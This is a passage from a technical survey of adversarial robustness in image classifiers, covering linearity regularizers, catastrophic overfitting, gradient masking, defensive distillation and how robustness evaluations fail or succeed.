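Adversarial training is more accurate than LLR under the weak attack but less accurate under the very strong one. Its accuracy drops 8.0 points between the two attacks, compared with 3.1 for LLR. CURE also drops 3.1 points and TRADES only 2.2, so LLR is not the only method with a small drop. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training leaves some gradient masking.

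CURE also comes closer to adversarial training in the table. The published CURE network trails the published adversarially trained one by 7.0 points, but the gap is 3.4 points when both use the same training recipe. Qin and colleagues credit the better results mostly to the learning-rate schedule. The result of comparing two penalties can therefore depend more on the training recipe than on the penalties.

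On a deeper network, the Wide-ResNet-40-8, LLR reached 52.8% accuracy under the very strong attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 45.5% for CURE. The published TRADES network, which has a different size, reached 52.6%, so LLR matched the best earlier result without clearly beating it.

LLR's largest advantage was on ImageNet at 4/255. A ResNet-152 trained with LLR using two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under the Untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Accuracy without an attack was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. On 128 of Google's TPU chips, LLR training took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36. The evaluation used 1,000 images and left out the Multi-Targeted attack, which would have needed a search for each of the 1,000 classes.

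LLR did poorly at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, about the same as adversarial training (6.3%), but its accuracy without an attack was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large for the task, because the perturbations are visible and add faint parts of other objects to the image. Requiring the loss to stay linear over such a distance also makes it hard for the network to separate the classes.

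### Catastrophic overfitting

The collapse with one or two steps is called catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on single-step attacks becomes moderately robust and then, often within one epoch, loses all robustness to multi-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

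They explain the collapse as a failure of linearity. FGSM finds the worst perturbation in a neighbourhood if the gradient is the same throughout it. To check this, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In the epoch of the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports a matching jump in the error of the first-order prediction. With TRADES, which takes ten steps, that error stayed negligible throughout training.

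Once the surface bends, single-step training makes matters worse, because it lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM reaches while the loss can rise closer to the image. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show this in *SORA* by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although both steps go in the same direction. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists only perturbations of about the size used in training. This is a bad case for a linear margin estimate, since the score along the ray can cross the boundary, return to the correct side and cross again farther out.

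A random starting point before the FGSM step delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it does so by making the perturbations shorter on average, since a linear prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance, and not by making them more diverse, as had been suggested. At a budget of 8/255, the random start shortens the average perturbation to about the length of a plain 7/255 FGSM step. Training with that plain step reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step, all with early stopping. Training with the random start still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

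Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Alignment is high at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for very wide random networks of this kind, and they measured 0.85 for the ResNet-18. This agrees with the theorems on random networks described earlier and explains why FGSM training works for a while.

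### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy is to add a penalty to FGSM training that keeps the gradients aligned:

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where each coordinate of η is uniformly random between −ε and ε. Unlike LLR, this GradAlign penalty needs no inner search, and unlike CURE it ignores the length of the gradient. It triples the training time of FGSM, though, because of double backpropagation. The penalty contains a gradient with respect to the input, and updating the weights requires differentiating through that gradient.

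They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 46.7 | 13.6 |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.3 | 25.4 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6 | 28.9 |
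| 2-step PGD | 48.4 | 9.9 |
| 2-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| 10-step PGD | 50.0 | 33.2 |

At 8/255, all three gradient penalties prevent the collapse, and the differences between them are small. At 16/255, GradAlign is 3.5 points ahead of CURE, and the gradient-length penalty fails in some runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its invariance to the gradient's length.

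In the two-step PGD rows, GradAlign added about 20 points where training was collapsing but did not improve training that was already stable. Similarly, on ImageNet, FGSM did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign made almost no difference to adversarial accuracy. So the penalty preserves the strength of the training attack, but there is little sign that more alignment makes a stable network more robust.

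It is also unclear whether training has to target linearity itself. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that, in experiments on a simple network, high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but was not necessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign by aligning the logits instead of the gradients at the two points, which halved the training time and gave better results. Adding noise to the images without any alignment also prevented the collapse.

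### ELLE

A linear function has a property that we can check without any gradient: its value at a point between two others is the matching weighted average of their values. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, build their penalty, ELLE, on this. For each image they draw two random points a and b from the neighbourhood and a random number t between 0 and 1, and they penalize

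|ℓ((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b)|²

If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the quantity inside the bars has magnitude t(1 − t)/2 times |(a − b)ᵀH(a − b)|. The penalty therefore measures curvature along a random line. It needs three extra forward passes and more memory, but no double backpropagation. Training took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for FGSM alone and 15.89 for GradAlign.

Because ELLE measures error along a random line, it could almost miss curvature confined to one direction. If that direction involves all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the worst error of the first-order prediction in the neighbourhood, which LLR's inner search targets, is about 28,000 times the average interpolation error that ELLE samples. This matters less in catastrophic overfitting, where Teymourian and colleagues infer from their measurements that the loss curves strongly in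 almost all directions.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared single-step methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. ELLE-A is a version of ELLE that turns on the penalty when the interpolation error is unusually large, then lets the penalty decay. The LLR in this comparison uses a random perturbation instead of the inner search, so it is weaker than the original. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

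| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR, random perturbation | 75.0 / 42.2 | 42.8 / 16.9 |
| CURE | 77.7 / 43.6 | 52.5 / 18.3 |
| GradAlign | 80.5 / 44.7 | 44.4 / 17.5 |
| ELLE | 80.1 / 42.8 | 59.7 / 18.3 |
| ELLE-A | 79.8 / 44.3 | 59.2 / 18.0 |
| 10-step PGD | 79.1 / 47.0 | 59.6 / 24.8 |

The five single-step methods' accuracies under attack differ by at most 2.5 points at 8/255 and 1.4 points at 16/255. None of the five matches ten-step training, and the gap is wider at 16/255. ELLE's advantages are speed and, at 16/255, higher accuracy without an attack.

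ELLE held up better in long training than other methods that use little compute. After 200 epochs at 26/255, a Wide-ResNet trained with ELLE had 14.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while one trained with N-FGSM, which adds larger random noise to the image before the FGSM step, had 0.0%. At 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse and was more accurate than ELLE (41.9% against 39.4%). On ImageNet, ELLE-A was also slightly less accurate than N-FGSM at both budgets. Combining the two was better than N-FGSM alone at 8/255 (14.6% against 13.3%) but worse at 2/255 (42.2% against 44.5%).

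Li and Yu used a third method to keep the penalty's compute low, adding the error of the first-order prediction to single-step training, both when generating the perturbation and when updating the weights. Their method reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1.5 minutes per epoch, while GradAlign reached 44.1% at 3.3 minutes. With an extra rule that stops the training loss from falling too low, it reached 45.8%. They report using 3% of the compute of ten-step training, but much of the reduction comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, their method uses about 11% of the compute.

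### SORA

SORA, the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, leaves the loss surface unpenalized and adapts the attack to its curvature. Let g be the loss gradient at the starting point, p the vector of its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start of the step and p·g′ at its end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope falls at a constant rate, and the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, at a step size of

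α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

For example, if the slope halves after a step of 0.02, the peak is at 0.04. If the slope has not fallen, there is no peak ahead, so the method takes its largest allowed step, 2ε.

Training already computes g for the attack, and extending the weight update's backward pass by one layer gives g′, so measuring curvature takes little extra computation. The measurement lags, though, because SORA sets the step for each batch from a moving average of the ratio over earlier batches. SORA also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the computed size. With these settings and a budget of 8/255, the step shortens only when the slope at its end falls below about 68% of the starting slope.

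The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can serve as a warning signal. In one run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but needs an extra gradient, and ELLE's measure changed later.

Teymourian and colleagues fixed one set of hyperparameters for every method and compared the methods across datasets. AAER penalizes adversarial examples whose loss is lower than it was before the attack step. The table shows accuracy without an attack, then under AutoAttack, for a budget of 8/255. PathMNIST contains medical images, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

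| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 / 1.9 | 49.4 / 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 / 1.9 | 48.3 / 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 / 35.5 | 57.3 / 18.6 |

The large gap on PathMNIST depends partly on the choice of baselines. ELLE also kept its robustness there, though it used more time and memory. The fixed hyperparameter settings come from earlier work, mostly on CIFAR-10, and could put the older methods at a disadvantage. Teymourian and colleagues respond that a hyperparameter search found no setting that worked well for the competitive baselines on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

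Adapting the step size was the most important part of the method. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.6% with the full method and 17.2% without the computed step size. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest step almost throughout training, so the loss was already linear enough that the step rarely needed to be reduced.

### What a small linearity error implies for the margin

During training, these methods most clearly succeed at making a low-computation attack nearly as strong as a high-computation one. This does not always hold at test time. A GradAlign network's accuracy fell from 47.6% under PGD to 44.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255. SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST was 57.5% under FGSM, 45.6% under ten-step PGD and about 35.5% under AutoAttack, so its loss surface was still far from linear.

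For the margin, the bound from the start of this section gives a guarantee. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, the correct class has a probability above one half and the label cannot have changed. The slope term is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so the l-infinity margin exceeds ε whenever

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x) < log 2

With γ at 0.1, the other two terms can add up to 0.59, while a γ of 10 makes the condition useless. In practice, the inner search may miss the largest error, so the computed value is a lower bound on γ and the guarantee is only approximate.

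The guarantee also holds only within ε of the input, but the linear margin estimate often has to extrapolate farther. For the LLR network, the strongest attack found no error within 8/255 on about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. For most of these images, the boundary probably lies outside the neighbourhood that the penalty flattened, where a small γ does not constrain the slope of the score.

GradAlign constrains a different part of the estimate's error. With two classes, the loss gradient is parallel to ∇s, so the penalty depends only on how the direction of ∇s changes, and rescaling the score does not affect it. If that direction were constant all the way to the boundary, the boundary would be flat and perpendicular to the gradient, and the ray distance would equal the margin. The linear estimate could still be wrong, because the slope could change. In the introduction's linear classifier,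 the length of the loss gradient grows 75-fold between the input and the boundary, but the GradAlign penalty is zero throughout. PertAlign misses the same error because, to leading order, it measures only the change in the gradient perpendicular to the gradient itself.

Most of these studies report accuracy under attack and do not compare a linear margin estimate with a distance to the boundary. A footnote by Qin and colleagues comes closest to such a test, giving results for DeepFool, whose steps are linear margin estimates. The LLR network's accuracy was 65.9% under DeepFool, 13 to 15 points higher than under the Multi-Targeted attack. The gap was similar for CURE and for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues do not say how many steps DeepFool took or how they applied the budget, so some of the gap may come from the settings. Still, DeepFool missed about as many errors on the LLR network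 as on the others, whereas we would expect it to miss fewer if LLR had made linear steps reliable out to the boundary.

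## The view that a flat reading can be an artifact

A network can have a small gradient and low curvature at an input even when an adversarial example is close by. Some researchers therefore distrust flat readings, since the gradient at the input may carry no information about where the boundary is.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses "gradient masking" for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example because it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. Masking is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access to the network, and found that seven relied on masking.

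Masking also affects the linear margin estimate. A gradient that is too small makes the estimate too large, and one that is too steep makes it too small. If the gradient points the wrong way, the ray from the input may miss the nearby boundary.

### Saturated outputs

Take a two-class linear classifier whose correct class leads by m logits, and let a be the length of the gradient of the score difference. The margin is exactly m/a. Now suppose that someone linearizes the softmax probability p of the correct class instead of the logits. This probability has to fall to 1/2 and its slope is p(1 − p)a, so the estimated distance is

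(p − 1/2) / (p(1 − p)a) = sinh(m)/a

where sinh(m) is (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2. The estimate is too large by a factor of sinh(m)/m, which is about 1.8 for a lead of 2 logits, 15 for a lead of 5 and 1,100 for a lead of 10. The classifier and its boundary are the same in each case. Only the choice of output is at fault, because the probability is a score rescaling that flattens out where the network is confident.

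Curvature readings fail in the same way. At a lead of 10 logits, the second derivative of the cross-entropy along the gradient is about 5,500 times smaller than on the boundary, so the loss looks extremely flat there. The ratio km/a² from the correction factor is a better indicator of this problem. For the loss at this input, it is about 15,000, so the linear estimate is clearly unreliable.

In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17 logits. Software that computes the slope from p(1 − p) then gets a slope of zero, which makes the margin estimate infinite.

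The remedy is to use logits, which makes the estimate exact here but removes only the saturation in the softmax. Goodfellow points out that sigmoid units inside a network can also saturate until their gradient rounds to zero, and then the gradient of the logits vanishes too.

Saturation can affect networks that nobody designed as a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish filled from empty bubbles on voting ballots. They reached at least 99.9% accuracy, but some were so confident that gradients of the loss rounded to zero and attacks failed. Replacing the loss with one based on a ratio of logits fixed this.

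### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced. It uses a softmax that divides every logit by a number T, the temperature. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image.
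3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

Defensive distillation was designed to shrink the large gradients that attacks exploit. For fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the derivatives of the probabilities. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 reduced an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5% and shrank the gradients available to the attacker by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also resisted FGSM.

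A network trained at temperature 100, which divides its logits by 100, learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Multiplying the logits by 100 changes neither the boundary nor a linear margin estimate computed from logits, but it does change an estimate computed from probabilities. If the correct class leads by 2 logits, this scaling increases the error in the probability-based estimate from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of about 10⁸⁴.

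The original attack, which uses gradients to choose which pixels to change, succeeded on 0.45% of images. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by dividing the logits by the temperature before taking the gradient, which undid the multiplication, and making two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. It also succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

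A longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the loss with a difference between logits and succeeded on every image it attacked. The average l2 length of its perturbations on MNIST was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.60 and 0.33. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundary somewhat, but far less than the original attack suggested. As the temperature varied from 1 to 100 on MNIST, it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to an adversarial example.

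One of Carlini and Wagner's results does not fit the explanation. FGSM at first fails on distilled networks because the gradient is zero, but it still fails after division by the temperature restores the gradient, and they could not explain why. Restoring the gradient therefore does not always make an attack work.

They also compared logits with the loss along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit was nearly linear along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. But the gradient of the loss was about 500,000 times larger at the adversarial example than at the image.

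This is a strong argument for using logits, but weaker evidence that the linear estimate from them is accurate. For example, a score that rises as the square of the distance has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, but its slope at the start is zero, so its linear estimate of the margin is infinite.

Papernot and McDaniel later accepted that attackers can evade defensive distillation. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they linked the failure to gradient masking and proposed a modified version of the method.

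### Staircases and the CLEVER score

Using logits does not help if something earlier in the network blocks the gradient. Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network g. The staircase rounds each pixel value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels,

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

and the combined network is f(x) = g(h(x)). Its output is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and so is the Hessian. The linear estimate divides by zero, and any curvature measurement at a point finds a perfectly flat surface.

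The network is as sensitive as before. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and c is 255, the staircase leaves every 8-bit image unchanged, because its pixel values already lie on the staircase's levels. So f and g give the same answer on every such image, and any 8-bit adversarial example for g also fools f.

Goodfellow targeted CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an input is from the boundary without running an attack. It uses the slope-based guarantee m/L. To estimate the steepest slope L, CLEVER computes gradients at random points around the input and applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the largest ones. With the staircase in place, all the sampled gradients are zero, so CLEVER treats the function as constant and gives the network the best possible score.

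CLEVER assumes a limit on the slope, and a staircase has none at its jumps. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The slope then has a limit, but random samples rarely land on a ramp if the ramps are narrow enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each ramp must take up much less than 1/3,072 of a step for most samples to miss every ramp.

Goodfellow's broader concern is that someone who gets a good CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Rounding turns every computed function into a kind of step function, and CLEVER does not detect when numerical errors have removed the gradient.

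Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They note that the score uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and samples many points, which makes it likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. For staircases, they use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the staircase when computing the network's output but treats it as if it left its input unchanged when computing the gradient. They can do this because CLEVER is for people who know how the network processes its input.

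They tested this on a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, with 100 images and two transformations that block gradients. For the runner-up class, the transformations no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 with no transformation, 0.102 with pixel values reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The reply covers staircases that the evaluator knows about, but not networks that have learned to mask their own gradients, where there is no single layer to replace. Also, random sampling only estimates the steepest slope, so CLEVER's result is not a guarantee even when the gradients are sound.

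The same problem can occur with second derivatives. Weng and colleagues also propose a second-order score, which puts the largest sampled Hessian norm into the curvature-based lower bound on the margin. In a ReLU network, every sampled Hessian of the logits would be zero, so the score would be computed as if the surface were flat. They tested the score on a network with smooth tanh units. For the runner-up class, the first-order and second-order scores averaged 0.024 and 0.026, while the perturbations from a strong attack averaged 0.101.

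### Bumps near the input

A jagged surface can mislead the linear estimate without any gradient vanishing. Suppose that the score difference at a distance t along the ray is

s(t) = −1 + t + b·sin(100t)

The sine term is a ripple. If b is 0.02, the slope at the input is 3 and the linear estimate is 0.33. If b is −0.009, the slope is 0.1 and the estimate is 10. The true crossing is within 0.02 of 1 in both cases. The second derivative at the input is zero in both cases, so measuring curvature there would suggest that the estimates are reliable.

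Bumps can therefore make the estimate too small or too large. They can also trap an attack such as PGD, which climbs the nearest bump and stops there while a misclassified region lies farther out.

Adversarial logit pairing, a prominent defence, turned out to have such a surface. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an ImageNet network on clean and adversarial images and penalized the squared difference between the logits of each image and its adversarial version. Under the strongest of their attacks, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255, the network's accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks were targeted and took at most 10 steps.

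Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly. A targeted attack with up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6% and produced the target class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% are therefore accuracies of different networks.

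Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. On some images, the released network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network, and its loss was lower close to the image. An attack needed more steps but still succeeded. A linear margin estimate based on the loss at such an image would probably be too large, because the loss rises slowly at first and faster farther out.

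Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this defence and two variants that need less computation in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD with standard settings, then with more and larger steps, then with many random starting points as well (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets). The last column shows accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack.

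| Dataset and training | Standard PGD | Stronger steps | Many restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
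| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 | – |

The two variants provide almost no real robustness. The results for adversarial logit pairing are mixed. The Tiny ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues lost most of its accuracy, but Mosbach and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network kept 10.7%, more than the adversarially trained one. Their networks trained with both adversarial logit pairing and adversarial training also kept some robustness on all three datasets. The same network can therefore have both masking and real robustness, and its accuracy under one attack does not show how much is due to each.

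### What the checks catch and miss

The most direct check for a linear estimate is to measure curvature over a distance comparable to the margin. In the ripple example, the second derivative at the input is zero, but the slope varies between −1 and 3 on the way to the boundary when b is 0.02. The distance is hard to choose because the margin is unknown, and a masked gradient can make the linear estimate of it far off. Comparing only two gradients, as CURE's penalty does, can also miss a bump between them.

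Evaluating the score at the estimated point, as Yueksel's correction does, is simpler. In the ripple example with b = 0.02, the score difference at that point is −0.65 when it should be about zero, so the estimate is clearly wrong.

A search along the ray goes further and finds the actual crossing. It exposes errors due to saturation, since rescaling the score does not move the crossing, and it steps over small bumps. It has three weaknesses:

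- With a staircase, the gradient is zero and there is no ray to follow.
- A coarse search can jump over a narrow misclassified region, which catastrophic overfitting can produce.
- If the gradient points the wrong way, the ray may cross the boundary far away or never, although an adversarial example is close.

The other checks use attacks. An attack bounds the margin only if it succeeds, in which case the margin is no larger than the perturbation it found. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several attacks on about two dozen CIFAR-10 networks, so the checks can be compared. The table shows percentage accuracy for seven of the networks at a budget of 8/255, except in the "unbounded" column, where PGD has no limit on the perturbation. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defences.

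| Network | FGSM | PGD | Unbounded | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| CURE | 40.5 | 35.5 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 33.5 |
| FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
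| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on CURE. But SPSA finds far fewer errors than a good gradient-based attack, so its failure to beat one is weak evidence that the gradients are reliable. On Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, SPSA and PGD left almost the same accuracy, about 30 points higher than AutoAttack did. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, SPSA left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST when the true figure was at most 5.0%. They ran it only once per image, and a bumpy surface can hinder SPSA as well as gradient-based attacks.

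Using more steps and restarts is more effective against bumps, but an evaluator can't safely stop at any number. For some MNIST images, Mosbach and colleagues found that only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

Accuracy should also fall to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can turn every image into the same grey square. If it does not, the attack is failing. In the table, only Adversarial Interpolation fails this test. Feature Scatter and the catastrophically overfitted network pass, although their accuracy under weaker attacks is misleading. Intermediate budgets can reveal more. A network that Gomes trained on FGSM with a budget of 16/255 became more accurate as the perturbations grew, from 71.0% on clean images to 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255.

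Many researchers use symptoms like these as a checklist. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They concluded that passing all five items of a popular checklist does not rule out masking, because the five characteristics do not cover every case of it.

### Standard attack suites and their limits

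AutoAttack, a response to poorly tuned evaluations, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which does not change if every logit is multiplied by the same factor. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses no gradients. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one of the more than 50 published networks tested, often by more than 10 points.

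A fixed suite of attacks can still fail against an unusual defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a defence that feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. The combination rule, CrossMax, rescales these predictions and uses a high-ranking score for each class instead of the average.

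Zhang and colleagues first plotted the loss around an image and found extreme spikes. Fixing the random noise made the surface much smoother, though a local minimum remained. They then attacked the defence in stages, using 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Perturbations made with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 |
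| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 |

The defence therefore had at most a fifth of the robustness that AutoAttack suggested. An attacker could find most of the errors with gradients from a modified network, since a perturbation that fools the modified network usually fools the original too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to adapt attacks to each defence. Attacks can also have bugs. One in an earlier version of their study allowed perturbations ten times too large, and they recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

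Another test checks the evaluation instead of the network. It replaces the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack. An adequate attack should succeed on every input, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60%. This is one of the few checks with a known right answer. It might still miss masking that arises in the last layer, because it replaces that layer.

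*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) also looks for faults in the attack. It separates failures caused by the loss surface from failures of the optimization and gives an indicator and a remedy for each. For example, many attacks return the last point they reached, even when they passed through a misclassified point on the way. This fault affected the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. An indicator is better than an accuracy figure alone because it shows the evaluator what to repair, but it can detect only the failures its designers anticipated.

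### Masking as a matter of degree

Most of these checks give a yes or no answer, but Gomes proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients. One measure is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image. If the first gradient is a good guide, the two perturbations should point in similar directions. Another measure, PGD collinearity, is the similarity between successive perturbations within one PGD attack.

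At a budget of 8/255, the FGSM-PGD similarity was 0.77 for CURE, 0.72 for PGD adversarial training, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.12 for gradient clipping and 0.07 for the catastrophically overfitted network. This ranking roughly matches the gaps between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy, and computing the similarity takes much less compute than running AutoAttack.

However, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 0.06, even though it is not a defence and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The measure therefore gives low values for any sharply curved loss, and a low value indicates masking only if the network also appears robust. Gomes adds that values depend on architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust network for comparison.

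A third measure is more relevant to the linear margin estimate. Gomes compared the gradient of the score difference at an image with the gradient at the boundary point DeepFool finds. The cosine similarity was 0.90 for CURE, 0.34 for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.16 for Adversarial Interpolation. These are angles of about 25°, 70° and 81°, so the starting gradient was a poor guide to the boundary in the last two networks. Gomes considers this the worst of the measures for detecting masking, partly because it relies on DeepFool and partly because a robust network's boundary is farther away, which gives the gradient more room to turn. The network trained on FGSM at 16/255 scored 0.79, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

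Masking can also vary between training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) repeated TRADES training with the same settings, and some runs produced jagged loss surfaces and overestimated accuracy. Two measures of how well an attack has converged, FOSC and SGCS, changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fluctuated only slightly. TRADES showed little sign of masking in the comparison by Qin and colleagues, so a clean result for one network does not guarantee the same for another trained the same way.

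### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

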